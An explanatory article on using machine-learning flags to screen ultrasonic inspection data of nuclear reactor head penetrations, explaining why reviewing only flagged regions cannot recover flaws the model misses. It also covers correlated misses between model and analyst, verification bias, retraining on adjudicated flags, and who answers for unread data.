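# Human Review of AI-Flagged Defects and the Problem of Unchecked Misses

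## How inspection data are collected, screened and reviewed

Nondestructive examination (NDE) inspects a component for flaws, such as cracks, without damaging it. Inspectors send ultrasound, X-rays or electric currents into the part and judge from the response whether the material is sound. Many inspections now produce recordings, some of them kilometres long, which a qualified analyst traditionally reads in full. Developers now offer algorithms that screen the recording first and flag regions for a person to examine. Under full review, an analyst still reads the whole recording, with or without flags. Under flag-only review, the analyst is required to read only the flagged regions.

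The American Society for Nondestructive Testing reported in *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* that a machine-learning system at the Ringhals nuclear power plant in Sweden had, for the first time, evaluated data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. Qualification is a formal demonstration, before use, that an inspection can find the flaws it must find. The inspection covered the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel.

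### The penetrations and why they crack

A pressurised water reactor sits in a steel vessel with a thick removable lid, called the upper head. Between 60 and 80 tubes, known as penetrations or nozzles, run through each head, and most of them hold the drives that move the control rods, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, each tube is about 5 feet long and 4 inches across, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001). A J-groove weld on the underside of the head holds the tube in place. Above the weld, the tube fits tightly in its hole but the fit is not watertight, so only the weld, the layer of weld metal beneath it and the tube wall keep the reactor's coolant in.

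The older tubes are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues* recounts that designers chose it because they wrongly expected it to resist cracking in service. Hot reactor water combines with stress left by welding to slowly crack the metal, a process called primary water stress corrosion cracking. The first cracked upper head penetration was found at Bugey 3 in France in 1991.

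A crack that runs along the tube tends to leak, but one that runs around it, above the weld, can eventually cut through the tube, and the pressure in the vessel could then eject the tube and its control rod. In February 2001, workers at Oconee 3 found deposits of boric acid, each under a cubic inch, at 9 of the 69 nozzles. While repairing two of those nozzles, they discovered cracks that extended about 165 degrees around the tube. The plant's ultrasonic data already contained indications of both cracks (signals that may or may not come from a flaw). NRC reported that the operator had taken them for inconsequential surface cracking. Many plants have since installed new heads with a more resistant alloy, but inspection of the penetrations continues.

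### What an encoded examination records

In manual ultrasonic testing, an examiner moves a probe over the metal by hand and interprets the signal on the spot. In an encoded examination, a motorised drive carries the probe along a planned path, an encoder tracks its position, and a computer stores each signal with the place it came from. Interpretation happens afterwards, or "off-line", as Sanquist and Harrison (2021) describe it in their study for the NRC, *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*.

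A manual examiner who sees an odd signal can go back with a different probe angle, but an analyst working from encoded data has to use what the scan collected or ask for another scan. The analyst does have far more to look at: the raw waveform, and views of the metal from above, from the side and unrolled flat, all linked so that scrolling in one moves the others. Analysts can also set gates, which restrict the display to signals within a chosen range of strength or arrival time. Sanquist and Harrison list a badly set gate among the new errors that encoded analysis makes possible. The recording is kept after the inspection, so someone can read it again years later, and an audit of unreviewed data would be impossible without it.

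Time-of-flight diffraction is the usual technique for inspecting head penetrations. A holder inside the tube presses two small transducers against the wall, one above the other; one transmits and the other receives. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used this arrangement on tubes from a scrapped head, and its report, NRC's *Nondestructive and Destructive Examination Studies on Removed-from-Service Control Rod Drive Mechanism Penetrations* (2009), shows the three signals that matter. The lateral wave arrives first because it takes the shortest path, just under the inner surface. The echo from the tube's outer surface arrives last. If the wall contains a crack, a weaker signal arrives between them. It comes from the crack's edge, which scatters sound in all directions, so the signal hardly depends on the crack's tilt. Baker Hughes' *What is time of flight diffraction (TOFD)* calls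 this the technique's decisive advantage over ordinary echo methods.

The arrival time gives the depth. Let each transducer sit a distance s from the midpoint between them, let the crack tip lie at depth d below that midpoint, and let c be the speed of sound in the metal. Treating the wall as flat, the lateral wave takes 2s/c and the tip signal takes

t = 2√(s² + d²) / c, so that d = √((ct/2)² − s²).

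For example, if s = 12 mm, c = 5.8 mm per microsecond and the wall is 16 mm thick, the lateral wave arrives after 4.1 microseconds, the signal from a tip 9 mm down after 5.2, and the outer-surface echo after 6.9. As the probe pair moves past the tip, the path is shortest at the closest point and longer on either side, so the successive signals form an arc on the screen. Analysts look for these arcs and for gaps in the lateral wave, which is interrupted by a crack open to the inner surface. When PNNL's team found signals in one tube with the lateral wave intact, they concluded that the reflectors were buried in the wall.

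Some flaws leave no usable signal. In PNNL's calibration tube, the technique detected inner-surface notches 4 mm and 8 mm deep but did not detect a 2 mm notch. This is probably because, by the formula and numbers above, the signal from a tip 2 mm down arrives only 0.06 microseconds after the lateral wave. That is less than half a cycle at the 7.5 MHz PNNL used, so the two signals merge. An eddy current probe, which senses the surface layer electrically, responded strongly to the same notch. Neither a person nor software could be expected to find such a flaw in the ultrasonic data. The term "miss" therefore covers only flaws that are present in the data and that nobody reports.

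Screening is attractive because inspections produce so much data. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, reported in a technical brief of October 2022 that one head with 78 penetrations yielded 4.4 miles (7.0 km) of data. That is about 90 metres per penetration, or roughly 400 trips around the inside of a tube. According to EPRI Journal, a signal that deserves a closer look may occupy a quarter of an inch, which is about one part in a million of the total. The same article cites a PNNL estimate that one penetration takes about 90 minutes to read. At that pace, one person would need about 117 hours to read all 78, and the work has to be done while the reactor is shut down, often in shifts around the clock. PNNL (2025) also warns of a potential shortage of certified analysts.

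### How an algorithm turns data into flags

EPRI's screening tool is a machine-learning model. Its developers trained it on scans from retired vessels, new vessels and mock-ups, and added virtual flaws, which are flaw signals that software inserts into real data. For the head penetrations, they trained it to recognise the tip arcs and the breaks in the lateral wave. Staff copy the finished scan to a separate computer, which runs the model and returns a report. EPRI expects this to take about a minute. The model's version is frozen, so the same data always produce the same flags.

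Flags come in two forms. A region flag highlights a short stretch of data without marking the signal that triggered it, while an indication box encloses the signal itself. EPRI used region flags for the penetrations and was developing indication boxes for welds between dissimilar metals. Inspectors scan these welds with beams at many angles, and each angle produces its own channel. The software finds suspicious signals in every channel and merges those that belong together into one table entry. Boxes require a more complex model and more training data with finer labels. They also focus the analyst's attention more narrowly. An analyst who opens a flagged region has to search it and may find a second flaw unrelated to the flag.

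Either form is usually based on a score that the model computes for each region. The score is higher where the data look more like the flaws in the training set, and the model flags every region whose score reaches a threshold. The scores of flaws and sound metal overlap because a faint crack can look like noise and a rough weld boundary can look like a crack. Lowering the threshold catches more of the faint cracks but also sends the analyst more sound metal, and raising it does the reverse.

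Suppose a scan has 10,000 regions, of which 10 contain flaws. At a low threshold, the model might flag all 10 along with 490 sound regions, so the analyst reads 500. At a higher threshold, it might flag 8 flaws and 92 sound regions, so the analyst reads only 100 but never sees two of the flaws. The standards body ASTM (2021) notes in its guide to assisted defect recognition in radiography that a false positive is less critical than a false negative, which lets a defective part into service. EPRI's developers accordingly tuned their model to favor detection, and EPRI Journal reports that it still flagged only about 3 percent of the data in field trials.

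That percentage is the flag rate, the share of all data that the model flags, and it is easy to read too much into it. Write p for the share of regions that contain flaws, D for the chance that the model flags a flawed region, and f for the chance that it flags a sound one. Then

flag rate = pD + (1 − p)f.

Flaws are rare in service, so p is tiny and the flag rate is almost equal to f. The rate therefore measures the analyst's workload but gives almost no information about D. A model that flagged all 10 flaws and 90 sound regions would have the same 1 percent flag rate as the model that missed two. The rate also varies with the data being screened. EPRI's penetration model flagged under 1 percent of the unflawed data from a new head, 13 percent at a plant where most scans used a set-up that was rare in its training data, and between 13 and 59 percent on test specimens deliberately made with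 many flaws.

D is the probability of detection (POD) for the flagging step alone. POD is the chance that a given inspection system detects a flaw of a given type and size. Any stated POD has to include the type and size, because one model at one threshold can have a POD close to 1 for deep cracks and a poor one for shallow cracks. An average over both would depend mostly on the mix of cracks the testers included.

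### One penetration under two kinds of review

Suppose a penetration has a small crack, deep enough to leave a faint arc in the data. Technicians calibrate the equipment, position the probe and run the scan. An analyst then checks that the data cover the required volume and are of acceptable quality. These steps are the same whether a person or software will read the recording.

Under full review, the analyst opens the file, verifies the calibration and works through all 90 metres. At each indication, the analyst compares the views, consults earlier examinations and decides whether the signal comes from a flaw or from the shape of the part. The analyst measures the size and depth of each flaw, and also records harmless indications in enough detail to help whoever examines the tube next. The faint arc appears on the screen at some point in those 90 minutes. The analyst may overlook it or,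 as happened at Oconee, misread it, but has a chance to catch it.

Under flag-only review, the model screens the file first and the analyst opens only what it flags. In EPRI's 2022 field trial, this cut the 4.4 miles to 463 feet, or just under 2 metres per penetration. The analyst still compares, classifies, measures and records as before, and the model makes no final calls. Most of what it flags is harmless, and more than half of the flags in that trial came from weld boundaries or mechanical marks. If the model flags the faint arc, the analyst probably gives it fresher attention than in the eightieth minute of a full reading. If the model misses it, the analyst signs off the penetration without having opened that stretch of the file. EPRI mentions a variant in which the analyst also reads a margin on either side of each flag, but this helps only when the arc lies close to another flag.

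### The four outcomes

Every region of the scan is either flawed or sound, and the model either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Under full review | Under flag-only review |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw, flagged | The analyst sees it | The analyst sees it |
| Flaw, not flagged | The analyst sees it, without a flag | Nobody sees it |
| Sound region, flagged | The analyst sees it | The analyst sees it |
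| Sound region, not flagged | The analyst sees it, without a flag | Nobody sees it |

A flag on a sound region is a false call by the model, and the analyst can dismiss it. The number of false calls depends on how the term is defined. EPRI applied it only to the roughly 13 percent of flags that had no identifiable cause in the tube. It considered a flag on a disturbed weld boundary appropriate even where there was no crack.

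Sorting regions into the four rows requires knowing the true state of the metal, which researchers can arrange. In PNNL's evaluations of commercial models, a Level III inspector, the highest grade, checked each indication in the output against the known condition of the specimen. For the scrapped head, the laboratory cut up a nozzle to see what the ultrasound had missed. A plant cannot cut up a head that it means to put back into service. Its analysts can more or less determine the state of the flagged regions by examining them. The unflagged regions, some 97 or 98 percent of the data in EPRI's trials, are overwhelmingly sound but may include a crack, and under flag-only review no one examines them to find out.

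## Why reviewing flags cannot recover a missed flaw

Under flag-only review, a flaw reaches the report only if the model flags it and the analyst then accepts it as a flaw. Let a be the probability that the model flags a given flaw (the D of the flag-rate formula), and let h be the probability that the analyst accepts a flaw the model has flagged. The arrangement as a whole detects the flaw with probability

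P = a × h.

Since h is at most 1, P cannot exceed a. h covers only flaws that the model has flagged, so the formula holds even if the model's errors and the analyst's errors are correlated.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and a = h = 0.95. The model flags 950 of them. On average the analyst accepts 902.5 of those and dismisses 47.5, so the arrangement detects 90.25 percent of the flaws. A perfect analyst would accept all 950 and raise the figure to 95 percent. Training, rest or extra time could not raise it further, because the analyst never sees the other 50 flaws. A second analyst reading the same flags has the same limit. If that analyst also accepts 95 percent of the flagged flaws, independently of the first, and one acceptance is enough, the total rises only to 94.8 percent.

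Medical statisticians call this serial or conditional testing. If a clinic gives a second test only to patients who test positive on the first, a patient with a false negative on the first never gets the second. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a sequence performs badly if the first test is weak, even when the second is very good. EPRI reached the same conclusion for nuclear inspections. Qualifying a procedure requires 100 percent detection, so a procedure in which people review only the flagged regions can pass only if the model flags every flawed region in the trial. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), a recommended practice from the European network for inspection qualification (ENIQ), describes the model as taking over responsibility for the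 areas where it identifies nothing.

The limit applies separately to each type of flaw. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 flaws are deep and the model flags 99 percent of them, while the other 200 are shallow and it flags 79 percent. Overall detection is still 95 percent, but 42 of the 50 missed flaws are shallow, and analysts who review only the flags cannot raise detection of shallow flaws above 79 percent.

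### Series and parallel review

Flag-only review can still catch more flaws than full review by a person working alone. Analysts who read everything also miss flaws, including some at the Shearon Harris and Palisades plants that, according to Sanquist and Harrison, were clearly visible when reviewers went back to the recorded data. Suppose an analyst reading the whole recording without flags finds 80 percent of the flaws and so misses 200 in 1,000, about twice as many as the 97.5 lost under flag-only review. With h at 0.95, flag-only review finds more flaws than this analyst as long as a is above about 0.84. The misses under flag-only review therefore need to be compared with those under full review.

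The two arrangements do not necessarily miss the same flaws, however. If the model and the analyst miss flaws independently, an analyst who reads everything will find 40 of the 50 flaws that the model fails to flag. This is the argument for running the two in parallel. The analyst reads the whole recording without seeing the flags, the model screens it separately, and a finding by either one counts. With independent misses, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so together they find 99 percent of flaws.

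That figure is slightly too high, because someone still has to judge the flags on flaws the analyst did not report. If that person wrongly dismisses 5 percent of those flags, the total drops to about 98 percent. The arrangement also saves no reading time. ENIQ calls it the most conservative use of machine learning, but warns that the model's results could influence people even when the two analyses are meant to be independent.

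### When the model and the analyst miss the same flaws

The figure of 99 percent depends on independence, which is often a poor assumption. Write r for the chance that the analyst finds a flaw in a full review. The general formula, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a disease of sheep, is

P(parallel) = 1 − [(1 − a)(1 − r) + c].

Here c is the covariance between the two sets of misses. It is zero when they are independent and positive when a flaw that one misses is more likely to escape the other. In terms of the correlation ρ,

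c = ρ √(a(1 − a) r(1 − r)).

With a = 0.95 and r = 0.80, the square root is 0.087. A correlation of 0.3 makes c about 0.026, so both miss the same 3.6 percent of the flaws and the parallel figure falls to 96.4 percent.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws missed by both, per 1,000 | Of the 50 unflagged flaws, found by the analyst | Parallel detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 99.0% |
| 0.15 | 23 | 27 | 97.7% |
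| 0.3 | 36 | 14 | 96.4% |
| 0.46 (the maximum) | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the analyst misses four times as many flaws as the model. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that the detection rates of two tests limit how strongly their results can depend on each other. In this example, a correlation of 0.3 is about two-thirds of the maximum. It cuts the analyst's success on unflagged flaws from 80 percent to 28 percent, while success on flagged flaws rises slightly, to 83 percent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in general terms. When two tests depend positively on each other, the second becomes less sensitive among people the first test called negative and more sensitive among those it called positive. An analyst's success rate on flagged flaws may therefore greatly overstate the share of unflagged flaws the same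 person would find.

Misses become correlated when the same flaws are hard for both readers to detect. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) models this as a hidden factor that changes the sensitivity of both tests. In ultrasonic data, the factor could be faintness. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flaws leave a faint signal. The model flags all the clear flaws and half of the faint ones, or 95 percent overall. The analyst finds 86 percent of the clear flaws and 26 percent of the faint ones, or 80 percent overall. Within each group, their misses are independent. The model leaves 50 faint flaws unflagged, and the analyst misses 37 of those. Parallel review therefore finds 96.3 percent of the flaws, and the correlation between the readers' misses over all 1,000 flaws is 0.31, although neither reader has influenced the other.

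Training could increase the overlap between the flaws a model misses and those analysts miss. If a model learns from flaws that analysts have labelled, it will have no labelled examples of the kinds they habitually overlook. Developers can fill some of these gaps with virtual flaws if they think to include the right kinds.

Fanshawe and colleagues examined patients who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers. If repeat results were independent, two tests would detect 99 percent of cancers; with a correlation of 0.25, they would detect 96.8 percent. In fact, the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the two together detected 90 percent, no more than one test alone. Ten cancers are too few to establish the true rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 98 percent.

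*Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (Larouzee, Martin and Calmon, 2023) describes an example from a French nuclear plant, where inspectors radiographed a small weld in 2012, 2014 and 2015. Five qualified people made six interpretations of the films, and none recorded a linear image. In 2016, 13 months after the last examination, staff traced a leak to a jet of steam at the weld. Reviewers then went back to the films and found a 70 mm image at the edge of the weld root.

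If each of the six interpretations had an independent 20 percent chance of missing the flaw, all six would miss it about once in 16,000 times. We can't estimate the correlation between misses from this case, because it came to notice only after the readings failed and the reviewers knew that the weld had leaked. The case does suggest a shared cause. Interpreters were supposed to use the weld's manufacturing radiographs as a guide under the procedure, but the inspection companies had never requested them from the plant.

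Counting each reading as a separate flaw exaggerates the evidence for the same reason. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) notes that, for example, 100 flaws read by four inspectors do not carry the same information as 400 different flaws read by one. The analysis has to allow for differences between flaws as well as between inspectors.

If staff run a frozen model again on the same file, it will miss the same flaws. A new scan at the next outage gives the model another chance to flag a missed crack, because the probe position and noise will differ and the crack may have grown. But much of what made the signal hard to recognise may remain, so if each inspection has a 5 percent miss rate, the chance of missing the crack both times may be higher than 0.25 percent.

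### What the records can and cannot reveal

Consider the file that a flag-only review leaves behind. The scan has 10,000 regions. The model flags 200, and the analyst confirms flaws in 6 of them and dismisses 194. Nobody reads the remaining 9,800. Assume that the analyst judged all 200 correctly, and let x be the number of flaws among the unread regions. The model's detection rate is then

6 / (6 + x).

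| Flaws in the 9,800 unread regions (x) | Model's detection rate | Flagged | Confirmed | Dismissed | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 6 | 194 | 9,800 |
| 2 | 75% | 200 | 6 | 194 | 9,800 |
| 6 | 50% | 200 | 6 | 194 | 9,800 |

The review records only the last four columns, and they are the same in every row. A supervisor who checks the file for completeness, recalculates every percentage and rereads all 200 flagged regions still cannot tell a model that found every flaw from one that found half.

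The same records do measure false flags well. The model flagged 194 of the 9,994 − x sound regions, where x is the number of hidden flaws. The rate is 1.94 percent whether x is 0 or 6, because a few hidden flaws hardly change a total of nearly 10,000 sound regions. They have a much larger effect on the total number of flaws, since only six are known.

Almost all the unread regions are sound, but this is not very reassuring. With x = 6, a region picked at random from the 9,800 has a 99.94 percent chance of containing no flaw, even though the model has missed half the flaws in the component. The chance is high mainly because flaws are rare. It would stay above 99.8 percent even if the model flagged nothing and all 12 flaws lay among 10,000 unread regions.

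Reviewing flags from more scans does not help. After 50 such scans, the file would contain 300 confirmed flaws and 490,000 unread regions, and the detection rate would still depend on the unknown number of flaws in those regions. If the analyst wrongly dismissed a flaw, however, a second person could find it by rereading the 194 dismissed flags. To learn anything about x, someone has to get information about the unflagged data, for example by reading a random sample of it.

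Newborn screening has the same problem. *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone*, a systematic review of a blood test for a rare inherited disease, could not calculate sensitivity (the detection rate) from studies of screening programmes in use, because those studies had not followed up babies who screened negative. It could calculate sensitivity only from five studies that started with known cases. The test detected all 29 of those cases, but with so few cases, all from selected studies, the detection rate is much less certain than the number of babies screened might suggest.

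### Partial verification bias

Statisticians call the distortion partial verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive first test are more likely to receive the reference standard, the examination that settles whether they have the disease. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists referral bias and work-up bias among its other names. If researchers calculate accuracy from the verified patients alone, they overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, the share of healthy patients who correctly test negative. In inspection, the analyst's judgment is an imperfect substitute for the reference standard, and the flags determine which regions receive it.

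*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Imaging looks abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had biopsies, imaging detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent.

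The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal images had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One-eighth of those with normal images had it, which implies 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent. The correction assumes that, within each imaging result, patients who had biopsies were as likely to have cancer as those who did not. A few biopsy results can also change the estimate substantially. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal images had found 1 cancer instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87 percent.

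The correction scales up the proportion of flaws found in a verified sample of unflagged regions, and flag-only review provides no such sample. In the 10,000-region example, the analyst verified all 200 flagged regions and none of the other 9,800, so the estimate remains uncorrected at 6 out of 6, or 100 percent. Newer techniques also need verified unflagged regions. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) builds on a method that gives verified patients more weight the less likely they were to be verified. Under flag-only review, unflagged regions have no chance of being verified, so the method has no verified unflagged regions to weight.

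An analyst can substitute assumptions for the missing data, for instance that the misses follow some known pattern. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that the data can support only a limited number of estimates in such methods, and the rest must come from the assumptions. Here, the estimate of x would come entirely from the assumptions.

### Retraining on adjudicated flags

Developers often want to improve a model with data from the field, and the most convenient labels are qualified analysts' decisions on earlier flags. These decisions label each flagged region as a flaw or harmless but leave the unflagged regions unlabeled. Machine-learning researchers call this a selective-labels problem, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes it as closely related to partial verification bias.

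Suppose the 9,800 unread regions contain six flaws with an unusual shape that the model does not recognise. If the developers retrain it on the 200 adjudicated flags, it gets more examples of flaws it could already flag and none of the unusual shape, so it still misses that shape. They might also add the unread regions as examples of sound metal, since nearly all of them are sound. That would label the six flaws as sound, and training would tend to lower the model's score for their shape, which may make the model even worse at detecting it.

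A test on the same records would not expose the problem. Reviewers could confirm only flaws that the old model had flagged, so it scores 100 percent for detection on the six confirmed flaws. On these records, a retrained model can at best match that score and can improve only by raising fewer false flags. Developers who rely on them will therefore tend to select models that flag less.

Fewer false flags are a benefit. While preparing for its field trial, EPRI's team noticed that a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes kept triggering flags. They retrained the model on site with three files from the previous outage, and the flag rate fell from about 5 percent to 2 percent. After this kind of retraining, a real flaw that resembles the harmless condition could also lose its flag. EPRI's team checked the new model against benchmark data to make sure that detection had not deteriorated,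 which protects against losing the flaw types in the benchmark. The inspection company also ran its usual full analysis in parallel and reached the same results. A plant that already reviewed only flags would not have that second check.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on cases the model has selected can end as far from the right answer as the model's settings allow. In their example, 90 percent of cases have x = −1, 10 percent have x = +1, and all are positive. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a ceiling B, and estimates the probability that a case is positive as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Its users learn a case's true label only when θx is at least 0.

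Training on all the labels would set θ to 0 and give every case a probability of one half, which is a poor estimate but the best compromise such a simple model can make. Whenever θ is above 0, however, users learn the labels of only the x = +1 cases. Those are all positive, so retraining raises θ to its upper limit, B. If B is 5, the model then gives the other 90 percent of cases a probability of 0.7 percent. Those cases are all positive too, but users collect no labels that contradict the model's estimate.

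The example is deliberately extreme. An inspection model has far more adjustable numbers, and its developers can keep the original flaw examples in the training set each time they retrain, which should limit the drift. The proof still rules out any general guarantee that repeatedly retraining a model on its own selections will correct its errors.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that a model's accuracy on checked cases can fail to carry over to unchecked ones. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict from heart tracings which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination. On such patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On patients who had not had the examination, they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Because these patients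 had no heart diagnosis, the team used serious cardiac events within 30 days as a rough substitute. The cause of the reversal may also be absent from inspection. Doctors chose whom to test partly from symptoms and other information that the tracings did not contain, whereas a screening model selects regions from the same data it learns from. The result is a reason to distrust accuracy figures from checked cases alone, but it does not imply that an inspection model would do worse than guessing on unflagged data.

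Version control does not remove the problem. ENIQ sketches a scheme in which a qualified model stays frozen while a second model learns from new inspection data. Inspectors cannot use the second model's results until it becomes part of a later qualified version. This keeps unexamined changes out of inspections, but if the second model learns only from the first one's adjudicated flags, it gets no examples of the flaws the first one missed. It can learn from those flaws if analysts are still reading all the data.

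Insurers face a similar choice, because they can establish fraud only in claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes a trade-off between investigating claims that look suspicious based on past experience and investigating others to learn about new types of fraud. It cites earlier work on a set of claims, some of which had been investigated at random. The equivalent in inspection is to have analysts read some randomly chosen unflagged regions and add their verdicts to the training set. Most of these regions will contain only sound metal, but reading them gives developers a chance to find examples of flaws the current model misses.

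## Choosing which data a person must review

A plant that installs a screening model must decide which data its analysts still have to read. That choice determines whether anyone can find a flaw the model misses, and it largely determines how much time the model saves. ENIQ's 2021 recommended practice sets out the options for nuclear inspections, and the fifth issue of ENIQ's general qualification methodology still lists that document (ENIQ, 2026).

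### Four uses of a model

ENIQ describes four uses, which the table compares. The hours are for a head with 78 penetrations at 90 minutes each.

| Use of the model | Who can find a flaw the model misses | Analysts' time | What the plant has to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks the data after an independent human analysis | The analyst, who reads everything without flags | 117 hours, plus time to judge the model's extra flags | The human analysis, and also the model |
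| The analyst reads everything with the flags shown | The analyst, while reading the stretches between flags | About 117 hours | The human analysis and the model |
| The analyst reads only the flagged regions | Nobody, unless the analyst chooses to open other data | Perhaps 2.3 hours | Above all the model's detection and positioning of flaws, and the analysts who judge the flags |
| The model works alone | Nobody | None | The model's detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing |

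The 2.3-hour estimate is based on the flagged data in EPRI's field trial, which made up 2 percent of the total, and is accurate only if reading time is proportional to length. The true figure is probably higher because flagged stretches contain the hardest signals to judge. A plant should time its own analysts on flagged data before relying on the saving.

ENIQ concludes that a plant must qualify a model for any use, even as a second check, because the results can influence the analysts. A simple way to keep the model's flags from influencing the first analysis is to have the analyst sign and lock the report before anyone opens the model's output. However, an analyst who has learned to expect a good second check may still read less carefully.

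A full reading takes about as long with the flags shown as with them hidden. When they are shown, ENIQ makes the analyst responsible but still requires the model to be qualified, because the flags affect what the analyst does.

Flag-only review puts more emphasis on detection and positioning, because the analyst will open the right stretch of data only if the model flags the flaw in the correct place. If the model also sizes flaws or characterises them (for example, as buried or open to the surface), the plant has to qualify those functions too, since they may influence the analyst.

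ENIQ also treats a model as a partial substitute for human analysis if the model processes the data before an analyst reads them. Such a model raises no flags, and the analyst still scrolls through the entire recording, but if the processing removes a faint crack signal along with the noise, the analyst cannot find the crack. ENIQ expects the processing to improve the overall result, but requires qualification of every part of the analysis that it affects.

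### Who answers for the unflagged data

ENIQ writes that under flag-only review, responsibility for areas without indications "is taken over by the ML model". Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore structures, seems to take the opposite position in its guidance note on machine learning in inspection, writing that responsibility for inspection outcomes "remains with qualified personnel and organisations". The note is advisory and does not replace mandatory requirements.

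The two statements are compatible if ENIQ uses "responsibility" to mean the work assigned to the model and Lloyd's Register uses it to mean accountability for the result. In an unflagged region, the model alone determines that there is nothing to report, so the qualification has to show that it can do this. A model cannot be held accountable for a missed crack, so a person or an organisation has to be, but the principle does not specify which one.

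The analyst is a poor choice to answer for the unflagged data. Under flag-only review, the analyst may sign off a penetration after reading 2 of its 90 metres of data. Holding the analyst responsible for the other 88 would blame them for a miss they had no means of preventing. The people who could have prevented it are those who chose the model, set its threshold, accepted its qualification and decided that nobody had to read the rest. The procedure should therefore name the person or body that answers for the unflagged data, and the analyst's signature should cover only the regions the analyst read.

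ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) makes a related distinction for radiography. Assisted defect recognition helps an operator detect indications, and sometimes evaluate them, but the operator decides what happens to the part. Automated defect recognition classifies the part as acceptable or rejectable without an operator. The guide is written for assisted recognition and warns that automated recognition may need additional validation tests or controls.

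Flag-only review can involve both assisted and automated recognition. Suppose software screens the images of 1,000 castings and flags something on 30 of them. An operator examines those 30 and decides on each, which is assisted recognition. If the other 970 go into service without anyone opening their images, the software has in effect accepted them, which fits ASTM's definition of automated recognition. A supplier may still describe the product as assisted, so the buyer needs to ask what happens to parts with no flags.

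ASTM offers a safeguard for flagged regions. Its worked example of possible failures includes an operator who does not evaluate an indication the software has identified. To guard against this, the software provides a check box for each indication and does not register the inspection as complete until the operator has ticked every box. A part without flags has no boxes to tick, however, so this rule alone would let it through without anyone reviewing its data.

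The threshold also depends on the review arrangement. ASTM notes that software that only draws attention to abnormalities needs a significantly different setting from software whose output is a required or critical input to the operator's decision. A plant that moves from full review to flag-only review therefore cannot assume that its old threshold is still suitable. A high threshold might have been sensible under full review, because it spared the analyst distracting false calls and the analyst could still find the faint flaws that the software did not flag. Under flag-only review, the analyst would not see those flaws.

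### Margins and optional reading

An analyst who reads a margin on either side of each flag sees some of the unflagged data. Suppose the model flags 200 of 10,000 regions, spaced so that the margins don't overlap, and the procedure adds two regions on each side. The analyst then reads 1,000 regions instead of 200. If a missed flaw is equally likely to lie anywhere in the unflagged data, it has about an 8 percent chance of falling inside a margin, where the analyst could find it.

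Margins work better where flags and cracks cluster in the same places, as they tend to near the welds of head penetrations. Margins around neighbouring flags overlap there, so they take less time to read. A margin can also help analysts catch a flaw whose signal extends beyond the flagged stretch. But the data next to flags are not a representative sample of all the unflagged data, so a plant cannot estimate its total misses from what analysts find there.

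A review procedure could also let analysts open the whole recording without requiring them to read it. ENIQ's description of flag-only review already allows this. Suppose analysts choose to open 5 percent of the unflagged data and find 80 percent of the flaws in that portion. If the model missed 50 flaws, spread evenly through the unflagged data, the analysts will find two of them.

Even that small gain is unreliable. During a short outage, an analyst has good reason to open nothing extra, and unless the software logs which regions appeared on the screen, nobody can later tell how much the analyst read. Optional access also makes it less clear who is responsible for a miss. After a leak, a manager could point out that the analyst had all the data, although the schedule allowed time to read only 2 percent of it. If the plant relies on analysts to read some unflagged data, the procedure should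 specify how much and allow time for it.

### Two analyses of steam generator tubes

Inspectors of steam generators have long had two parties analyse the same data. In a pressurised water reactor, hot reactor water flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. These tubes are the thinnest part of the barrier that holds in the reactor coolant. Inspectors pass an eddy current probe through each tube, and a primary and a secondary analyst read the recording independently. A resolution analyst then resolves any disagreements. An NRC-sponsored exercise imitated this practice with eleven teams, and all three members of each team reported independently. According to Quality Magazine, most procedures for this type of inspection call for two analyses and an independent third review.

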